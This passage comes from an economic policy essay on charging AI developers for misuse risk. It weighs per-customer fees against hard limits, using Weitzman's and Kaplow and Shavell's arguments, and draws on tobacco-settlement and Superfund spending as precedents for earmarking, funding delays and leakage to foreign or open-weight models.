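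As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to sell a biology tool to customers it hasn't vetted. Each of the first 1,000 customers adds $10,000 of expected harm. Each further customer adds $200,000, because the staff who watch for misuse can no longer keep up. The government doesn't know whether demand for the tool is weak or strong. In either case, each of the first 1,000 customers is worth more than $10,000 to the developer and no customer is worth as much as $200,000, so the best number of customers is 1,000.

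| Rule | Customers if demand is weak | Customers if demand is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $20,000 for each customer | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fee of $60,000 for each customer | 0 | 1,000 |
| Limit of 1,000 customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fee of $10,000 for each of the first 1,000, then $200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The limit avoids a mistake that each flat fee can cause. If demand is strong, the lower fee brings in the extra 2,000 customers, who add $400 million of expected harm, far more than the value of serving them. The higher fee leaves everyone without the tool if demand is weak.

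Weitzman's general result is that the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

A = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of precaution, c is how steeply that cost rises as the company takes more precautions, and b is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. If b is larger than c, A is negative and the limit is better. This happens when a small shortfall in precaution does much more damage than a small excess. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government only sets a price per flight, too few planes may come.

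Two of Weitzman's other points also favor limits for frontier AI. A price works best when there are many independent companies, because those that can take precautions cheaply then take more of them. There are few frontier developers, and they use similar methods. He also notes that a price works less well when officials can easily check whether a company passed a test but can't easily measure its performance on a scale. Checking whether a developer vets its customers is much easier than measuring the harm that each customer adds.

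Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* finds that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a fixed limit on emissions. One year's emissions add only a little to the gas already in the atmosphere, so missing the target slightly in any one year matters little. An engineered pathogen, by contrast, could do most of its damage after a single release.

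The main reply to Weitzman, Kaplow and Shavell's *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), concerns the last row of the table. They argue that his case for limits depends on the government charging the same rate for every unit. A charge that rises with the harm does as well as the limit in this example and better in others. If each customer were worth only $5,000 to the developer, the limit would still let it sell to 1,000 people and do $10 million of expected harm for $5 million of benefit. The rising charge would prevent this. Kaplow and Shavell show that even if the government is unsure about the harm, a charge equal to the expected harm is better than a limit. They point out that a limit is an extreme kind of charge, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it.

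Uncertainty about the danger is therefore not enough to justify a limit over a charge, because officials need some estimate of the harm to set either one. The better argument for a limit is that raising a charge later can't always correct the mistake of setting it too low. Kaplow and Shavell note that a government can adjust a tax rate as it learns how companies respond. This works for smoke, because a higher rate can reduce next month's smoke. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, however high the charge becomes. If a release condition proves too strict, the developer loses some months of sales, and the government can relax the condition later.

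Competition strengthens this argument. A developer may pay a very large charge to release its model first, but part of its gain is business that a rival would otherwise have won. The developer's willingness to pay therefore overstates what an early release is worth to society.

A government can combine taxes with rules. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) observed that taxes equal to the damage had rarely been feasible, and considered how to use prices together with set standards. Kaplow and Shavell cite a 1976 result by the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence that combining a single-rate tax with limits is better than using either alone. Faivre and Cen also see taxes on AI as a complement to other rules, not a substitute.

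In the earlier example, the government could forbid the release until the developer bought the $110 million safeguard. It could then charge the developer $25 million a year for the response costs it still expects to bear. The developer could not avoid the safeguard condition by offering $50 million. Asnières similarly charged late parents while keeping the power to exclude their children.

Exercises could show how much to rely on the limit rather than on a price. Officials could give a cyber-response team two simulated incidents at once, then five, then ten. If delays grew steadily, a price might be enough. If the team coped with five incidents but failed with six, the case for a firm limit would be much stronger.

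### How states spent the tobacco money

The 1998 settlement between states and cigarette companies put no restrictions on how the states spent the money. *Tobacco Settlement* (2007), testimony from Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 46 of these states allocated about $56 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2005. Health care got 30 percent, and closing gaps in state budgets took 22.9 percent. Programs to reduce smoking got 3.5 percent, or $1.94 billion, slightly less than the $2.01 billion that states gave to tobacco growers and to economic development in tobacco regions.

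How states used the money changed with their finances. In fiscal 2004, they used 44 percent of that year's payments to close budget gaps, but only 4 percent the following year. This wasn't necessarily a misuse, because the payments were meant to reimburse states for medical bills that taxpayers had already covered. That reasoning would not apply to a levy that legislators justify as a way to strengthen future defenses.

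States still spend little on prevention. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, they will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit in fiscal 2026. That is 3.4 percent of the $21.7 billion they will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and 22 percent of what the CDC recommends. Only Maine meets the recommended level. The campaign wants states to spend more, but its figures show much the same state priorities as the federal auditor's.

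Earmarking the money doesn't guarantee that it will be spent against the danger that produced it. Legislatures in 30 states and voters in six passed laws restricting how the tobacco settlement money could be used. In Colorado, the largest share of that money, 28.7 percent, pays for nurses to visit families at home, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). That program isn't mainly a defense against smoking. Legislators would have similar freedom with an AI levy reserved for "resilience" or "public safety", and much less if the law named disease surveillance and cyber response and set a share for each.

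### Whether a levy adds to the budget or replaces it

Taxes on oil and chemicals helped pay for cleaning up polluted sites under Superfund until they expired at the end of 1995. Taxpayers then replaced at least part of what the industries had paid, as general tax revenue became the trust fund's main source of money until Congress restored the two taxes (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A 2021 report put spending from the fund at roughly $1.2 billion a year over the previous several years (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

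Other funding doesn't seem to have replaced all the revenue from the taxes. The Tax Adviser, an accounting journal, says that funding for cleanup projects fell after the taxes expired. Environment America's *Reinstated 'polluter pays' taxes should speed up lagging toxic waste cleanup* says that the program languished for more than 20 years because it lacked money. However, Environment America campaigned on the issue, and Congress might have cut the program even if the taxes had continued.

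Cleanup grew after Congress restored the taxes. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's account of the program (EPA 2025), the agency committed just over $1 billion in fiscal 2023 and began new projects at 22 sites. It announced more than $1 billion for the following year, with new projects at 25 sites. But the infrastructure law that restored the chemical tax also gave the program $3.5 billion in one-time funding, so the growth can't be attributed to the taxes alone.

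Congress could replace money in the other direction when a levy begins. Suppose that it already gives disease monitoring $200 million a year, and a new levy on developers raises $100 million. If Congress leaves its own contribution alone, the budget rises to $300 million. If it cuts that contribution by $60 million, the budget rises only to $240 million. The share of the levy that strengthens the defense is

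(new budget − old budget) ÷ levy revenue

or 40 percent in this case. Taxpayers keep the other $60 million. They may be entitled to it if they have been paying for a danger that developers created, but it doesn't detect any more viruses.

Congress could reduce this displacement by releasing levy money only if the program's ordinary funding stayed at or above its earlier level, adjusted for inflation. It could also let the agency spend the levy without a yearly vote. A December 2022 law lets the EPA spend the previous year's Superfund tax receipts without a further appropriation. A later Congress could repeal either rule.

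It is hard to know what Congress would have spent without the levy. Researchers could compare the total budget of a program that receives levy money with the budgets of similar programs that don't, starting several years before the levy. For the tobacco settlement, they could compare prevention spending in states that restricted the money by law with spending in states that didn't. If the restricted money raised total spending by nearly its full amount, the case for earmarking would be much stronger.

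### The delay between payment and protection

Collecting money doesn't immediately produce a trained response team. Even revenue from the restored Superfund taxes, which support an agency that already had staff, took time to become usable. Congress restored the oil tax in August 2022, and collection began in January 2023. The EPA may spend one fiscal year's receipts in the next, so in October 2023, more than 13 months after the law passed, the first of this money became available without a new vote.

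A new AI program would then have to recruit, train and equip epidemiologists or security specialists. Open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks by only a few months, so if this preparation took two more years, attackers might by then have had free access to similar abilities for more than two years.

Governments can get the money sooner by borrowing. Of the $52.6 billion that states received from the tobacco settlement between 2000 and 2005, about $16 billion came from bonds that 15 states would repay from future settlement payments. States spent 5.4 percent of their tobacco money on this debt. Borrowing also doesn't make anyone learn faster. A government could hire private security firms for the first few years, but it would be competing for the same specialists as the companies under attack.

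This delay is another reason for release conditions. If a model's safety depends on a laboratory detecting an outbreak within three days, the developer could limit access until the laboratory has done so in a realistic exercise. The laboratory's detection time is a better measure of whether the defenses are ready than the amount the levy has raised. Developers would object to waiting for a slow government. A deadline may be the fairest answer, after which the government would have to justify any further delay with evidence about the model.

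### Developers and models that escape the charge

Economists call it leakage when an activity moves to where a rule or tax doesn't reach. Faivre and Cen expect that companies facing taxes on electricity or water may look for places with lower taxes and move computing abroad. Moving would help a developer avoid a government charge on data centers, but not one on sales to American customers.

A charge for market access would reach many foreign developers. A French or Chinese company that sold a model to American businesses would owe the same percentage of those sales as OpenAI would owe of its own. If it didn't pay, the government could forbid American cloud providers to host its service. The threat matters only to companies that want American customers. An attacker who pays a foreign service in cryptocurrency, or uses a stolen account, won't appear in the sales figures.

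A charge on sales also misses models released with open weights. The government could instead charge for a model's tested capability when the developer publishes the weights, since the developer cannot reverse the release afterward. This would discourage some free models that help researchers and small companies, and the government would have no way to make a foreign developer pay if it publishes weights abroad and seeks no business from American customers. Charging American websites that host the files would move some downloads to other sites, but the model would remain available.

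Exempting small companies creates another gap, because a start-up can also release a dangerous model. The government could close it by requiring only companies above a revenue threshold to pay for the laboratory, while applying the release conditions to any company whose model tests above a capability threshold.

A small amount of leakage can cancel a safeguard's net benefit. In the earlier example, the $110 million safeguard prevents $125 million of expected harm a year. Suppose some of the attackers it stops switch to another model and carry out a fifth of the attacks it would have prevented. The safeguard then prevents only $100 million of harm, which is less than its price. It breaks even at 12 percent leakage. Leakage is less of a problem for a cheaper safeguard, or for one that stops impulsive attackers who wouldn't look for another model.

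This objection applies to liability, insurance and release conditions as much as to a levy, because they all work through developers that the government can reach. It applies much less to public defenses, which can work no matter which model an attacker uses. If leakage is high, the government should expect less from developers' safeguards and spend more on its own defenses. But the developers it can charge would then object that they were paying for defenses against their competitors' models.

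A country can still act before others do. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends Weitzman's earlier analysis to governments that respond to one another's pollution policies. If their uncertainties are independent, each government can choose between a price and a limit by applying the original test to its own costs and benefits. Uncertainties about AI probably aren't independent, because developers in different countries use similar methods. The result also concerns only the choice between a price and a limit, and neither would protect a country from a model published abroad.

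Investigators could measure leakage by recording which models attackers used before and after a charge took effect. They would also need to count attacks that used no AI and compare countries with and without the charge. If attacks using models subject to the charge fell and attacks using other models rose by the same number, the charge would have shifted attacks between models without reducing them. If total attacks fell relative to countries without the charge, developers' safeguards would have made a difference even though some attackers had switched models.
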